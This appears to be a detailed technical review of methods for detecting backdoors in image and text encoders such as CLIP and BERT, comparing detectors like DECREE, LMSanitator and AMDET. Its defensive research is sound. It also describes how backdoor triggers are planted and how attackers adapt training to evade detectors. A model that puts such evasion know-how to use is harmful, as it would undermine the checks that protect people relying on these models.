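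| | CLIP-Inspector | Pixel | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.973 | 0.687 | 0.495 |
| Target classes identified, out of 40 | 37 | 24 | 4 |
| Harmless classes flagged, out of 2,180 | 3 | 55 | 140 |
| Time to scan 50 classes | Under 1 hour | 8 hours | 6 hours |

Both older methods favour triggers that change few pixels, while most of the attacks in this test change every pixel slightly, which probably explains much of the gap. Pixel and CLIP-Inspector each found all ten Blended targets, but Pixel found only two of the ten WaNet targets and CLIP-Inspector found eight. CLIP-Inspector can find a backdoor even when the planted trigger exceeds its limit on pixel changes. Blended's trigger changes pixels by at least 40 levels, ten times what CLIP-Inspector allows, but a much weaker pattern was enough to activate the same backdoor.

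The comparison shows that Neural Cleanse transfers badly to this setting, at least as Jindal and colleagues adapted it, but this doesn't make it useless on ordinary classifiers, where it did well on patches. The comparison is also limited to models that share one version of CLIP and one way of tuning it.

CLIP-Inspector's three errors were a false alarm on a clean model for aircraft types, a missed WaNet backdoor in a model for textures and a missed BadCLIP backdoor in a model for satellite images. These models were among the least accurate on classes they hadn't seen in training. Jindal and colleagues suggest that the attacker's class stands out less when a model already confuses its classes. They add that nobody would bother to backdoor such a poor classifier, but this is unconvincing for the satellite model, which was about 90% accurate on the classes it was tuned for.

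The test was also somewhat easier than a real audit. For datasets with long lists of classes, Jindal and colleagues scanned 50 names and made sure the attacker's class was among them. An auditor who doesn't know the target has to scan the whole list. At an hour per 50 classes, scanning 1,000 classes could take up to 20 hours, and each additional class could produce another false alarm.

An attacker who knows about the search can make it harder. Jindal and colleagues trained models to respond to the exact trigger and ignore noisy copies of it, so that an approximate trigger would fail. This also lowered the attack's success rate from 99% to 64%. They report that CLIP-Inspector still caught eight of the ten models. In one of the two misses, the recovered trigger worked on less than half of the images. Counting every such case as a miss would exclude another model, where the trigger worked on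 32%, and leave seven.

They also fine-tuned each backdoored model on images with the recovered trigger and correct labels. The planted triggers' average success rate fell from 84% to 6%. It fell only to 53% when random noise replaced the recovered trigger, and to 47% when they used a trigger recovered for the wrong class. The recovered triggers evidently share something specific with the planted ones.

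### What each method must know in advance

CLIP-Inspector can also find backdoors inside an encoder, as long as the encoder is part of a classifier. Jindal and colleagues planted three different patterns in CLIP's image encoder, without a meta-net, and the same search identified the target class each time. Three models are too few to estimate a detection rate, but the result does show that the method depends more on the candidate list than on where the backdoor is. The table lists where each method gets its candidates and includes the encoder test in *UNICORN* for comparison.

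| Method | Candidates | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|
| *UNICORN*'s encoder test | One reference image per class | A guess that includes the attacker's class |
| SSL-Cleanse | Clusters of embeddings | Unlabelled images that resemble the attack target, and a good estimate of the number of clusters |
| InverTune | 1,000 ImageNet class names | The matching text encoder, clean images and a reason to suspect the model |
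| CLIP-Inspector | The classifier's own class names | The complete tuned model, 1,000 unrelated images and a limit on the trigger's strength |

Sun and colleagues argue that their list is broad enough for most attacks. If the target isn't among the 1,000 names, a related name should show the rise instead. The WaNet result supports this, because "agaric" rose almost as much as "mushroom". They didn't test it directly by removing "mushroom" from the list and repeating the search. A target with no close relative on the list, such as a person's name or a company's logo, would be even harder to detect.

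A finished classifier can only output the classes on the list, so the list includes every output an attacker could target. But if the company later uses the encoder for another task, it will need new candidates and another scan.

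## Searching continuous vectors in language encoders

A text encoder can also carry a backdoor, with a rare word or short phrase as the trigger. The pixel searches above can't find such a trigger because they use gradients to make small changes to the input, and words can't be changed in small steps.

### Why gradients do not lead to a word

A language encoder splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with an input vector from a fixed table. The calculation after this step is continuous, so gradients pass through it. The table lookup has no gradient because tokens are discrete, with no token between number 4,000 and number 4,001.

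A vocabulary of V tokens allows Vᵏ triggers of k tokens, and trying them all would take too long. The language encoder BERT, for example, has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, which allows about 932 million two-token triggers and 28 trillion three-token triggers.

A defender can skip the embedding lookup and change the input vectors directly. *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) explains why this seldom leads to a word. Training exposes a model only to the vectors of real tokens, so its behaviour on other vectors is largely undefined. Many of these other vectors can produce the attacker's label, and a search is likely to end at one of them.

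### Searches that insist on words

Shen and colleagues' method, DBS, keeps the search tied to real tokens. For each position in the trigger, it uses a weighted mix of the input vectors of all the tokens in the vocabulary:

v = Σⱼ αⱼ e(cⱼ), where αⱼ = exp(wⱼ/λ) / Σᵢ exp(wᵢ/λ)

Here e(cⱼ) is the input vector of token j. The weights αⱼ are positive and add up to 1, and the search changes the numbers wⱼ from which they are computed. A higher temperature λ spreads the weights more evenly. For three tokens with w = (2, 1, 0), a temperature of 5 gives weights of about 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27, and the resulting mixture corresponds to no word. A temperature of 0.2 gives about 0.993, 0.007 and almost 0, so the mixture is practically the first token's vector.

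DBS starts with a high temperature and lowers it gradually. If it started with a low temperature, the loss would have many steep peaks and the search would get stuck on tokens that don't activate the backdoor. The attacker trained the model to respond to the real trigger, so that trigger has a low loss at every temperature. If the loss stays high after the temperature falls, the search must be in the wrong place, and DBS restarts from a random point or raises the temperature again.

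DBS repeats the search for each label and flags the model if the lowest loss is below a threshold. Shen and colleagues tested it on 1,584 models from TrojAI, a set of public backdoor-detection challenges, and on 120 models with stealthier backdoors. It was more accurate than all four methods they compared it with, by up to 43 percentage points.

*PICCOLO* (Liu, Shen and colleagues) targets the complex triggers against which earlier methods had become less effective. According to *LMSanitator* (Wei, Meng and colleagues, 2023), PICCOLO replaces the tokeniser and lookup table with an equivalent module that gradients can pass through. It then optimises a likelihood for each word in a vocabulary and checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to the words it finds.

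A more recent method, *BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), produces real words without sending gradients through the text. A large language model rewrites clean sentences, and the suspect classifier's loss on the rewritten sentences shows how close they come to activating the backdoor. The language model revises its instructions after each round. In one example, it recovered the trigger "cf" in three rounds. Retraining the classifier on the rewritten sentences with their correct labels lowered the average attack success rate from 93.3% to 14.3% over 12 tests, some of which used a biblical writing style or a sentence structure as the trigger.

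All three methods need labels. *BadLLM-TG* also requires the poisoned training set, which supplies the language model's first guesses. For a backdoored encoder, Shen and colleagues suggest training a classifier on top and scanning the classifier, as defenders have tried with Neural Cleanse. Wei and colleagues tested this approach with PICCOLO, and it failed on the kind of backdoor they studied.

### Backdoors tied to an invented vector

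Wei and colleagues argue that a defender should recover what a trigger does to the encoder without recovering its wording. Their detector, LMSanitator, targets attacks in which the attacker makes up an output vector v for each trigger and trains the encoder to output roughly v for any text containing that trigger. The attacker's goals are the same as BadEncoder's, except that v needn't be the embedding of any real text. Because attackers don't know what classifier someone will build on the encoder, or which class it will assign to v, they usually plant several triggers with different vectors. If a company builds a spam filter on the encoder, the attacker can try each trigger and keep one that gets spam through.

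Wei and colleagues planted six triggers per encoder, including "cf", "mn" and "tq". They made the vectors by dividing the output into four equal blocks and filling each with 1 or −1. They describe the six vectors as orthogonal, but at most four vectors of this form can be orthogonal to one another, so some of the six must overlap or point in opposite directions.

They were mainly concerned with prompt tuning, which leaves the encoder's weights unchanged, so a backdoor in those weights stays in place. With ordinary fine-tuning, which updates the whole encoder, the attack weakened as the training data grew.

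### What counts as an exceptional output

LMSanitator searches for an "exceptional" output, which is far from the sentence's normal output and nearly the same for every sentence. Wei and colleagues based this definition on two observations of a backdoored BERT. When they inserted the trigger words and 200 random other words into the same sentence, one at a time, the triggers moved the output much further than the other words did. They then inserted a trigger into 200 different sentences, and the previously scattered outputs gathered at almost one point.

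To find one, LMSanitator inserts seven trainable input vectors at a random position in each clean sentence. Wei and colleagues chose seven to allow for triggers of up to three words. A second copy of the same encoder processes the sentence without the extra vectors. Call the output with them F and the output without them F₀. The distance loss is

L_D = −average of MSE(F, F₀)

where MSE is the mean squared difference between the coordinates. Suppose a sentence's normal output is (0.2, −0.1, 0.4, 0.3) and the inserted vectors change it to (1, 1, −1, −1). The squared differences are 0.64, 1.21, 1.96 and 1.69, so the loss is −1.375. The default threshold is −0.1, so this is a very large change.

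The diversity loss measures whether different sentences now receive the same output. For each output coordinate, it treats the values across the batch as shares of a whole and computes their negative Shannon entropy. Entropy is highest when all the shares are equal. For four sentences, it is 1.39 with shares of 0.25 each and 0.94 with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. For Wei and colleagues' batches of 32 sentences, the maximum is ln 32, or about 3.466. Their default threshold requires an entropy of at least 3.446, so the outputs have to be almost identical.

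The search needs both losses because inserted vectors can disrupt each sentence in a different way, which gives a large distance without any agreement between sentences. Wei and colleagues also saw this happen in clean encoders.

### Finding several backdoors in one encoder

The loss is flat in most places, so a single search often finds nothing. On RoBERTa-large, a larger encoder similar to BERT, only about one search in 20 succeeded when the encoder had one backdoor. LMSanitator therefore runs many short searches. Each search starts from the input vectors of a different group of real tokens. It takes large steps until it reaches a steep area, then takes steps 100 times smaller.

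The searches may keep returning to the same backdoor. To discourage this, LMSanitator adds a third term that involves the outputs cᵢ it has already found:

L_P = −maxᵢ MSE(F, cᵢ)

The full loss is L_D + L_div + 0.5 · L_P. As written, the third term pushes F away from the earlier output that is already furthest from it, although pushing it away from the nearest one would seem more useful. The term still helped on a backdoored BERT-base, where LMSanitator found three different output vectors after 53 searches with the term and only two after 1,000 searches without it.

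LMSanitator discards a search result if any coordinate of the inserted vectors lies outside the range in the encoder's table, or if the outputs still differ too much between sentences. It flags the encoder if any result remains after 30 searches.

The first check is fairly weak, because a vector can have every coordinate within the normal range and still be far from the vector of any real token. LMSanitator therefore doesn't show that a user could type something to produce the same output.

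### Detection results

Wei and colleagues tested LMSanitator on 480 clean and 480 backdoored encoders and found an accuracy of 92.8%. Their results add up to 29 false alarms and 40 missed backdoors, and the number missed varied by attack.

| Attack | Output that the attacker fixes | Backdoored encoders missed |
|---|---|---|
| POR | The vector that summarises the whole text | 2 of 120 |
| NeuBA | The vector that summarises the whole text | 18 of 120 |
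| BToP | The vector for a blank that the model has to fill in | 1 of 120 |
| POR-NER | The vectors of all ordinary tokens | 19 of 120 |

RoBERTa-large accounted for 27 of the 40 misses, while RoBERTa-base had none. Wei and colleagues conclude that the search has more trouble converging on larger models and recommend running it more times on them. Large encoders have grown a lot since then, so this difficulty could be a problem.

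The test conditions also helped the defender in two ways. Wei and colleagues found that each architecture needed its own thresholds and step size, which they tuned on five encoders per architecture that they had backdoored themselves with BToP. A defender would have to repeat this tuning for an unfamiliar architecture. The researchers also replaced any test encoder on which the attack had not fully converged, and these incomplete backdoors might be harder to find.

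Planting several triggers also makes a backdoored encoder easier to detect, because finding any one of them is enough. When Wei and colleagues planted only one POR trigger, LMSanitator detected 77% to 80% of the backdoored RoBERTa-large encoders and at least 97% of those with the other three architectures.

A developer who wants to keep using a backdoored encoder needs to find all of its backdoors. Wei and colleagues ran 1,000 searches on each of 42 encoders with six backdoors apiece and found 239 of the 252 backdoors. They would still have found 228 if they had stopped after 200 searches without a new result. They also found some vectors that nobody had planted. At least one came from two triggers acting together, because inserting "qt" and "pt" into the same sentence produced nearly the same output.

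Wei and colleagues repeated the search on two backdoored encoders that NeuBA's inventors had released publicly. LMSanitator found all six vectors in the RoBERTa model and five of six in the BERT model. This tested LMSanitator on backdoors that others had planted, though for published research rather than a criminal attack.

Detection took between 6 and 44 minutes per encoder on a single graphics card, and the full search took between 3.5 and 24 hours.

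### Why PICCOLO does not converge here

To compare LMSanitator with PICCOLO, Wei and colleagues planted six POR backdoors in each of 12 encoders. They trained a classifier on each encoder to sort news articles into four topics and ran PICCOLO five times per topic, or 20 times per encoder. They also ran LMSanitator 20 times per encoder. PICCOLO converged in 8 of its 240 runs and never found a planted trigger. The words it returned changed the classifier's label for other reasons. LMSanitator converged in 93 of its 240 runs and found at least one of the attacker's vectors in every encoder.

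Wei and colleagues explain the failure by plotting the loss around a correct trigger. The area of low loss was wide enough for PICCOLO to reach in an attack on a particular classifier, but narrow and surrounded by peaks in POR. PICCOLO also adds layers in front of the encoder to represent words, which lengthens the gradient's path. LMSanitator adds no layers, and its area of low loss was larger.

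The two methods also had different tasks. PICCOLO has to find particular words, while LMSanitator can use any input vectors that produce the attacker's output. Wei and colleagues removed PICCOLO's final check of word sensitivity because it assumes the backdoor is in the classifier, not the encoder. Removing the check could have affected which results PICCOLO accepted, but doesn't explain why so few runs converged.

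The evidence about DBS is weaker because Wei and colleagues left it out of the comparison, although they report that it also struggled to converge. They argue that it differs from PICCOLO only in how it filters out bad solutions, which can't help if the search never finds a good one. However, they blame PICCOLO's failure on a rough loss, which DBS's high starting temperature is supposed to smooth. DBS might therefore do better, and a direct test would be worthwhile.

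### Using the recovered outputs to check incoming text

The vectors LMSanitator finds can help locate the trigger when someone uses it, even though the method doesn't recover the trigger's wording. The defender stores only the signs of each recovered vector's coordinates. For each new text, a monitor compares the signs in the encoder's output with the stored ones and flags the text if more than 80% match.

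In the four-coordinate example, the recovered signs are (+, +, −, −). A triggered text might give (0.9, 1.1, −0.8, −1.2), which matches all four. The normal output (0.2, −0.1, 0.4, 0.3) matches only one. Real encoders have 768 or 1,024 coordinates, so an output should rarely match more than 80% of the signs by chance. Wei and colleagues found that triggered texts usually matched more than 90% of the signs and clean texts fewer than 70%.

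After flagging a text, the monitor removes one word at a time and runs the encoder again. If removing any single word doesn't make the match disappear, it tries removing two neighbouring words, and so on. Once the match disappears, the classifier uses the remaining text. The defender finds the actual trigger by deleting parts of a real message, which is much easier than searching the whole vocabulary.

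With the monitor in place, the attack success rate fell below 1% in 40 of 72 experiments and below 5% in 50. It stayed above 15% in five. Wei and colleagues had added any vectors that the search missed to the monitor's list, so these figures measure how well monitoring works when the list is complete. In their timing test, checking the output added about 11% to the running time.

The monitor depends on the encoder's weights staying the same. If a developer fine-tunes the encoder, triggered outputs move away from the attacker's original vector, and the stored signs may no longer match.

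### When all the tokens in a text become alike

*Assimilation Matters*, by Wang and colleagues, introduces AMDET, a detector for the text encoders of CLIP and related models. AMDET looks for similarity within a single text, whereas LMSanitator compares different sentences. The encoders produce an output vector for every token, and Wang and colleagues measured the average cosine similarity between all pairs of these vectors in a text, as DECREE does for the embeddings of a batch of images. In texts with a trigger, the average was typically about 0.8, clearly higher than in ordinary texts. They call this effect feature assimilation.

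They attribute it to attention, the part of a transformer that lets tokens exchange information. In each layer, a token takes in an average of "value" vectors from other tokens, weighted by attention. In an ordinary text, most of the attention weight goes to a marker at the start, but in the backdoored encoders it moved to the trigger.

This explains why the tokens become alike only with a further assumption, since they all attend to one token in both cases. Wang and colleagues' proof assumes that the start marker's value vector is small compared with those of the other tokens, while the trigger's is not. For example, two tokens with values (0, 1) and (0, −1) might each give 90% of their attention to a shared token and 10% to themselves. If the shared token is a trigger with value (1, 0), the results are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.9, −0.1), with a similarity of 0.98. If it is a start marker with value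 (0.1, 0), the results are (0.09, 0.1) and (0.09, −0.1), with a similarity of about −0.1.

Wang and colleagues also tracked an encoder during backdoor training and saw the similarity between tokens rise as attention moved to the trigger. This supports their explanation, although both changes could have a common cause.

### AMDET's search and stopping conditions

AMDET inserts one trainable input vector v just after the start marker of each prompt. The prompts in the main tests were 4,000 descriptions that people had written for an image generator. Write P for a prompt, P̂ for the same prompt with v, f for the suspect encoder and g for a reference encoder that the defender trusts. The search minimises the sum of three losses over all prompts:

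- Assimilation: minus the sum of cos(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs of token vectors in f(P̂). This makes the tokens alike.
- Deviation: cos(f(P), f(P̂)). This moves the output away from the prompt's normal output.
- Anchor: cos(f(P̂), g(P̂)). This favours a vector that affects the suspect encoder and the reference encoder differently.

The reference is OpenAI's official CLIP or an earlier version of the suspect model. Unlike LMSanitator's second copy, it is a different model from the suspect and receives the prompt with v included. Wang and colleagues weight the last two losses by 0.1 in their method description but by 1 in their experimental settings, so anyone reproducing the results may have to try both.

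AMDET flags the encoder as soon as v meets three conditions on a separate set of prompts:

- At least 99% of the prompts have an average token similarity above 0.8.
- In at least 95%, the output with v has a negative cosine similarity with the normal output, so the two vectors are more than 90 degrees apart.
- At least 80% of the curvature values around v are positive, a condition that filters out natural backdoors.

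If the search ends without meeting all three, AMDET treats the encoder as clean. AMDET relies on the shared vector v to give every prompt the same output, because none of the losses compares one prompt with another.

### Results on 3,600 encoders

Wang and colleagues tested AMDET on 1,800 clean and 1,800 backdoored text encoders. The triggers were 1 to 15 tokens long, and the attack target was either a text or an image. In the table, recall is the share of backdoored encoders that AMDET flagged, and precision is the share of flagged encoders that were backdoored. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high. The last column compares the outputs produced by v and the real trigger.

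| Encoder | Attack target | Recall | Precision | F1 | Similarity to the real trigger's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Text | 91.7% | 87.3% | 89.4% | 0.86 |
| CLIP | Image | 90.7% | 87.7% | 89.2% | 0.88 |
| LongCLIP | Text | 98.0% | 88.3% | 92.9% | 0.83 |
| LongCLIP | Image | 94.7% | 87.9% | 91.1% | 0.83 |
| SigLIP | Text | 79.7% | 100% | 88.7% | 0.51 |
| SigLIP | Image | 78.7% | 100% | 88.1% | 0.49 |

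AMDET's average F1 was 89.90%, and a scan took about five and a half minutes. Assuming the clean encoders were evenly divided among the six settings, AMDET flagged about 13% of the clean CLIP and LongCLIP encoders and none of the clean SigLIP encoders.

Recall was lower for SigLIP, at about 79%, and the recovered outputs were less like those of the real triggers. Wang and colleagues suspect that SigLIP's training objective spreads its embeddings more widely, which would make the target harder to recover. The fixed thresholds may also be too strict for SigLIP, since the method missed more backdoors but raised no false alarms. Lower thresholds might catch more of its backdoors but also raise some false alarms.

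One inserted vector was enough to detect backdoors even with long triggers. On CLIP, recall stayed above 90% at every trigger length. A single vector can have the same effect on the output as a 15-token trigger, even though it can't spell out the tokens. This is good evidence that a defender can detect a backdoor without knowing the trigger's wording or length.

The choice of prompts mattered more for recovering the target than for detection. Recall was above 92% whether the prompts came from the image generator, a set of picture captions or sentences written by ChatGPT. But the similarity to the real trigger's output was 0.89 with the generator prompts and only about 0.7 with the other two.

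When an attacker who knew the method trained the backdoor to keep token vectors apart, AMDET's recall hardly changed.

### How much depends on the reference encoder

In a separate test on CLIP, Wang and colleagues removed one loss at a time. The full method had a recall of 97.3% and a precision of 75.7%. Recall fell to zero without the anchor loss and to 48.6% without the assimilation loss. Removing the deviation loss raised recall to 100% but lowered precision to 55.8%, close to the 50% a detector would get by flagging every encoder in a test with equal numbers of clean and backdoored encoders.

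The anchor loss may matter so much because official CLIP has natural backdoors. An encoder fine-tuned from it probably shares many of them, and without the anchor loss the search might settle on one, which the curvature condition would reject. Penalising agreement with the reference steers the search towards behaviour that only the suspect encoder has. Wang and colleagues didn't examine the failed searches, so this explanation is a guess.

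Wang and colleagues say AMDET needs no prior knowledge of the training data, trigger, target or downstream classifier, but it does need a related encoder that the defender can trust. Such an encoder is easy to find when the suspect model is a modified copy of CLIP, since anyone can download the original. It is harder to find when the suspect model was trained from scratch, or when the earlier version might contain the same backdoor. LMSanitator needs no trusted encoder for its search, although its thresholds depended on tuning.

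### How this differs from searching pixels

The table compares the text methods with DECREE, the closest image method.

| Method | What the search varies | What the loss compares | What the defender recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DECREE | A mask and a pattern of pixels | Embeddings of different images | A visible trigger, but not necessarily the planted one |
| DBS and PICCOLO | Weights over tokens or words | A classifier's output with a candidate label | Words, if the search converges |
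| LMSanitator | Seven input vectors | Outputs for different sentences, with and without the vectors | The attacker's output vector |
| AMDET | One input vector | Tokens within a text, the normal output and a trusted encoder | An input vector with the trigger's effect, and an estimate of the target's embedding |

LMSanitator and AMDET both search the space of input vectors and measure the encoder's outputs. Wei and colleagues describe LMSanitator as inverting the output, but it changes the output only by changing the input vectors, so the result still shows how the encoder responds to a change in its input.

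A recovered input vector is weaker evidence that a usable trigger exists than a recovered pixel trigger is. A pixel trigger can be added to a real photograph, but an input vector can only enter the encoder after the embedding table lookup. A defender with access to the weights can test the vector this way, but no one can type it into a spam filter.

DECREE evaluates a trigger by its size, while LMSanitator and AMDET fix the number of inserted vectors in advance and measure their effect, which is closer to CLIP-Inspector's approach.

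Inserted vectors can stand in for a trigger with fixed wording, but a trigger based on writing style or sentence structure changes every text differently. A style trigger might still produce an output that LMSanitator could find with its own input vectors, because the search doesn't have to reproduce the trigger. Wei et al. and Wang et al. didn't try this, since they tested only fixed words and phrases.

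## Do triggered inputs always receive similar embeddings?

DECREE and LMSanitator both look for a change that gives very different inputs nearly the same output. An attack can succeed even when the outputs differ, because each triggered image only has to be closer to the attacker's class than to any other.

Suppose every triggered embedding has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the target, and the rest of each vector points in a random direction perpendicular to the target. Two such embeddings have an average similarity of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If no other class has a similarity as high as 0.6 with any of these embeddings, a zero-shot classifier gives every triggered input the attacker's label. The attack then succeeds 100% of the time, although the average similarity between triggered embeddings is far below the 0.99 that DECREE's search requires. Whether triggered embeddings concentrate therefore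 depends on how the attacker planted the backdoor.

### Where the similarity comes from

BadEncoder trains the encoder to give triggered images of every kind roughly the same embedding as the target, which also makes their embeddings similar to one another.

Zheng and colleagues note that in SSL-Backdoor and CTRL, the two poisoning-only attacks they studied, adding the trigger to images outside the target class doesn't consistently produce similar embeddings. Both attacks add the trigger only to training images of the target class, such as airplanes. Contrastive learning then pairs two altered views of the same triggered airplane, which the encoder can match by the trigger, the airplane's shape or both. The training data contains no triggered ships, so training doesn't force the encoder to give the trigger more weight than a ship's own features.

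Poisoning can still give triggered inputs similar embeddings if the trigger appears on varied images. In Carlini and Terzis's attack on CLIP, many kinds of triggered images have captions about one target, so training pushes the encoder to ignore everything but the trigger. The variety of images that carry the trigger probably matters more than whether the attacker controls training.

### The attacks DECREE misses

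Feng and colleagues acknowledge that DECREE may fail on pervasive triggers and stealthy attacks. They tested it on three poisoning-only attacks on image encoders. It flagged one, CorruptEncoder, with a recovered trigger size of about 0.08, but missed SSL-Backdoor and CTRL, whose recovered triggers both measured about 0.23. The clean encoders they show scored between 0.111 and 0.191, so a threshold high enough to catch the two missed attacks would also flag all of those clean encoders.

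Zheng and colleagues put DECREE's accuracy on such attacks at about 50%. They say Feng and colleagues acknowledge this, but they show no test of their own. A detector that labeled every encoder clean would also score 50% in a test with equal numbers of clean and backdoored encoders, so the figure is consistent with the two misses, but it isn't a measured detection rate.

The attacks also differed greatly in strength. In Zheng and colleagues' encoders, SSL-Backdoor's patch succeeded on 38% to 48% of images with CIFAR-10 and 32% to 35% with ImageNet-100. Feng and colleagues required an attack success rate of at least 99% for the encoders with image targets in their main test.

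A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose the trigger moves a share p of the images exactly to the target, while the others keep a similarity of 0.2 with one another and with the target. The average similarity is then

p² + 0.2 × (1 − p²)

The average is 0.28 for a success rate of 32%, 0.38 for 48% and 0.98 for 99%. When the backdoor is weak, DECREE has to add a lot to the planted trigger before the average reaches 0.99, and the resulting trigger may be as large as one for a clean encoder.

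CTRL was a stronger attack, so weakness is a less convincing explanation for why DECREE misses it. Both DECREE and Neural Cleanse count a faint change to every pixel as a large trigger, which is why Neural Cleanse misses CTRL and probably why DECREE does too.

A weak backdoor can still be dangerous. If an attacker can submit three different photographs and each has an independent 32% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 69%.

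The same attack's success rate can also vary widely between experiments. SSL-Backdoor succeeded less than 10% of the time in tests by Feng and colleagues, but 51% of the time in Chen and colleagues' tests of DEFUSE. When Chen and colleagues tested the Platonic Defense, SSL-Backdoor was one of seven attacks with an average success rate of 99.18%, so its own rate must have been at least 94%. They didn't run DECREE on those encoders, so it remains unclear whether DECREE misses SSL-Backdoor because of how the attack works or only because the version it was tested on was weak.

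### What it cost to avoid detection

Feng and colleagues reply that spreading out the embeddings of triggered images weakens the attack. They tested this with an attacker who knows how DECREE works and adds a term to the attack's loss that penalizes similarity between these embeddings. The resulting encoder passed DECREE with a trigger size of 0.14, but the attack success rate on STL-10 fell from 99.9% to 69.9%.

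The two goals do conflict. By the relation behind DECREE's loss, if triggered images have an average similarity of 0.9 with the target, their average similarity with each other is at least 0.81. However, the attack only needs triggered images to get the label the attacker wants, which may require much less similarity to the target.

Evading DECREE may also reduce the attack's success rate by less than 30 percentage points. With half the penalty, the attack succeeded 93.6% of the time, and DECREE still flagged the encoders, with an average trigger size of 0.084. The threshold of 0.1 lies between the trigger sizes at this penalty and the original one, so a penalty between the two might have been enough to evade detection. With twice the original penalty, the success rate fell to 31%.

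Feng and colleagues ran this test on one architecture with one kind of penalty, so it doesn't show that every attacker must lose this much attack success to pass DECREE. Hou and colleagues report that later attacks can pass it without such a loss.

### Re-tests of DECREE

Hou and colleagues compared their detector, DeDe, with DECREE. The table shows DECREE's detection results and the success rates of the planted triggers. Hou and colleagues measured these rates with a downstream classifier trained on clean data, and again after poisoning 1% of that data.

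| Attack | Success with clean downstream data | Success with 1% poisoned | Did DECREE flag the encoder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 99.9% | 100% | Yes |
| CLIP Backdoor | 98.4% | 100% | Yes |
| DRUPE | 96.3% | 100% | No |
| CTRL | 63.8% | 95.4% | No |
| BadCLIP | 11.7% | 98.3% | No |

(CLIP Backdoor is Carlini and Terzis's attack, and BadCLIP is the one in Sun and colleagues' tests.)

DRUPE is DECREE's most important miss because it is a strong, training-controlled attack with a patch trigger, the kind DECREE was built to find. The BadCLIP result is weaker evidence about DECREE because, with clean downstream data, the trigger worked only 11.7% of the time, barely above the 10.2% for an encoder without a backdoor. *DeDe* also leaves DECREE's scores blank for CTRL and BadCLIP in its table, explaining that DECREE applies only to patch-like triggers, so Hou and colleagues may not have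 completed a search on those encoders. One verdict per attack is too few to estimate a detection rate.

Hou and colleagues also tested how well DECREE picks out individual triggered images, a task it was not designed for. They compared the recovered trigger with the same area of each image. The AUROC was about 0.35, worse than guessing, even on the two encoders that DECREE had correctly flagged.

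Chen and colleagues also scored DECREE image by image. It caught 76.7% of triggered images for CLIP Backdoor but only 0.1% for BadEncoder. Feng and colleagues had flagged all 297 of their BadEncoder encoders, so the 0.1% evidently measures something else and shouldn't count as a failed replication. I found no independent test of SSL-Cleanse, and none of the papers on the four defences described below includes one.

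### Checking inputs as they arrive

Hou and colleagues argue that a defender should detect the backdoor when it is used, by looking for images whose embeddings don't match their content. The defender then doesn't have to guess the trigger's shape or assume that triggered images have similar embeddings.

DeDe, BackdoorIDS, DEFUSE and the Platonic Defense all work this way. They can protect a system in use, but they don't let a buyer check an encoder for a backdoor beforehand, because the buyer has only clean images and a backdoored encoder behaves normally on those. If a trial produces no alarms, the encoder may be clean, or nobody may have used the trigger yet.

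### Rebuilding the image

DeDe trains a decoder to reconstruct images from the suspect encoder's embeddings and a few patches of each original image. It hides 90% of the image during training and 99% during detection, so the reconstruction depends mainly on the embedding. It flags an image when the squared error of the reconstruction exceeds 1.5 times the average training error.

In tests where half the images carried a trigger, DeDe detected between 85% and 100% of them, depending on the attack, and wrongly flagged between 0% and 15% of clean images. It detected 97.6% of the triggered images from DRUPE, an attack that DECREE had missed.

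These error rates may be optimistic. For each attack, the share of triggered images caught and the share of clean images flagged add up to almost exactly 100%. This suggests that Hou and colleagues chose the threshold at which the two error rates were equal, which requires knowing which images have triggers. The AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, ranged from 0.91 to 1.0. For CTRL, they also hid less of the image and added random-noise images to the training, adjustments that a defender who didn't know the attack might not make.

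Other teams had much less success with DeDe. In the *BackdoorIDS* tests, it caught 89% of triggered images for BadEncoder but only 7% for BadVision, an attack on the encoder inside the chatbot LLaVA. It also wrongly flagged between 19% and 30% of clean images. Chen and colleagues found that DeDe performed close to chance on several attacks, and attribute this to their larger images, which were 224 by 224 pixels. Image size can't be the whole reason, because DeDe caught every triggered image from CLIP Backdoor when Hou and colleagues tested it on CLIP with images of the same size.

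DEFUSE, which Chen and colleagues published in August 2026, reconstructs the meaning of an image instead of its pixels. They take a diffusion model, an image generator that turns random noise into a picture in small steps, and train it to use the suspect encoder's embedding in place of a written prompt. A trusted encoder, DINOv2, then embeds the original image and the generated one. DEFUSE flags the original if the cosine similarity between the two embeddings is too low.

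Two pictures of the same dog in different positions can differ at almost every pixel but still have similar DINOv2 embeddings. For CLIP Backdoor, comparing DINOv2 embeddings gave an AUROC of 0.997, while squared pixel error gave 0.735.

Across seven attacks on ImageNet, DEFUSE detected between 75.5% and 98% of triggered images, and between 77% and 92% of its alarms were correct. Both figures were lowest for CTRL. DEFUSE detected 80% of triggered images for DRUPE and 85% for SSL-Backdoor.

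Half the images in this test seem to have been triggered, which makes detection look more reliable than it would be in practice. For BadEncoder, the published rates imply that DEFUSE flagged about 17% of clean images. If only 100 images in 10,000 carried a trigger, it would catch 93 of them but also flag about 1,700 clean ones. Chen and colleagues ran a test in which 1% of the images were triggered and each defence could discard at most 10% of the data. Almost all the defences failed. DEFUSE and one other detector remained effective, but only against CLIP Backdoor.

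After an alarm, the picture DEFUSE generates may show the attacker's target, such as a banana. A buyer without a triggered image can't learn this target in advance.

### Masking the image

BackdoorIDS, from March 2026, needs only the suspect encoder and the incoming image. It divides the image into 256 patches and hides them one at a time in random order, embedding the image after each step. It stops after hiding three quarters of the patches, because even a clean image's embedding changes abruptly when little of the image remains.

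As a mask covers more of a clean image, the image's embedding changes gradually. A triggered image's embedding hardly changes while the trigger still works, because it depends mostly on the trigger. Once the mask covers enough of the trigger, the embedding changes abruptly to reflect the rest of the image.

To detect the jump, BackdoorIDS measures the average cosine distance between the first five embeddings and multiplies it by a constant, 5 for small encoders and 50 for CLIP and LLaVA, to get a radius. A clustering algorithm then links embeddings that are within this radius of each other. If the average distance is 0.002 and the constant is 5, the radius is 0.01, and a jump of 0.4 splits the sequence into two clusters. A clean image with an average distance of 0.03 has a radius of 0.15, so its gradually changing embeddings stay in one cluster. BackdoorIDS flags any image that produces more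 than one cluster.

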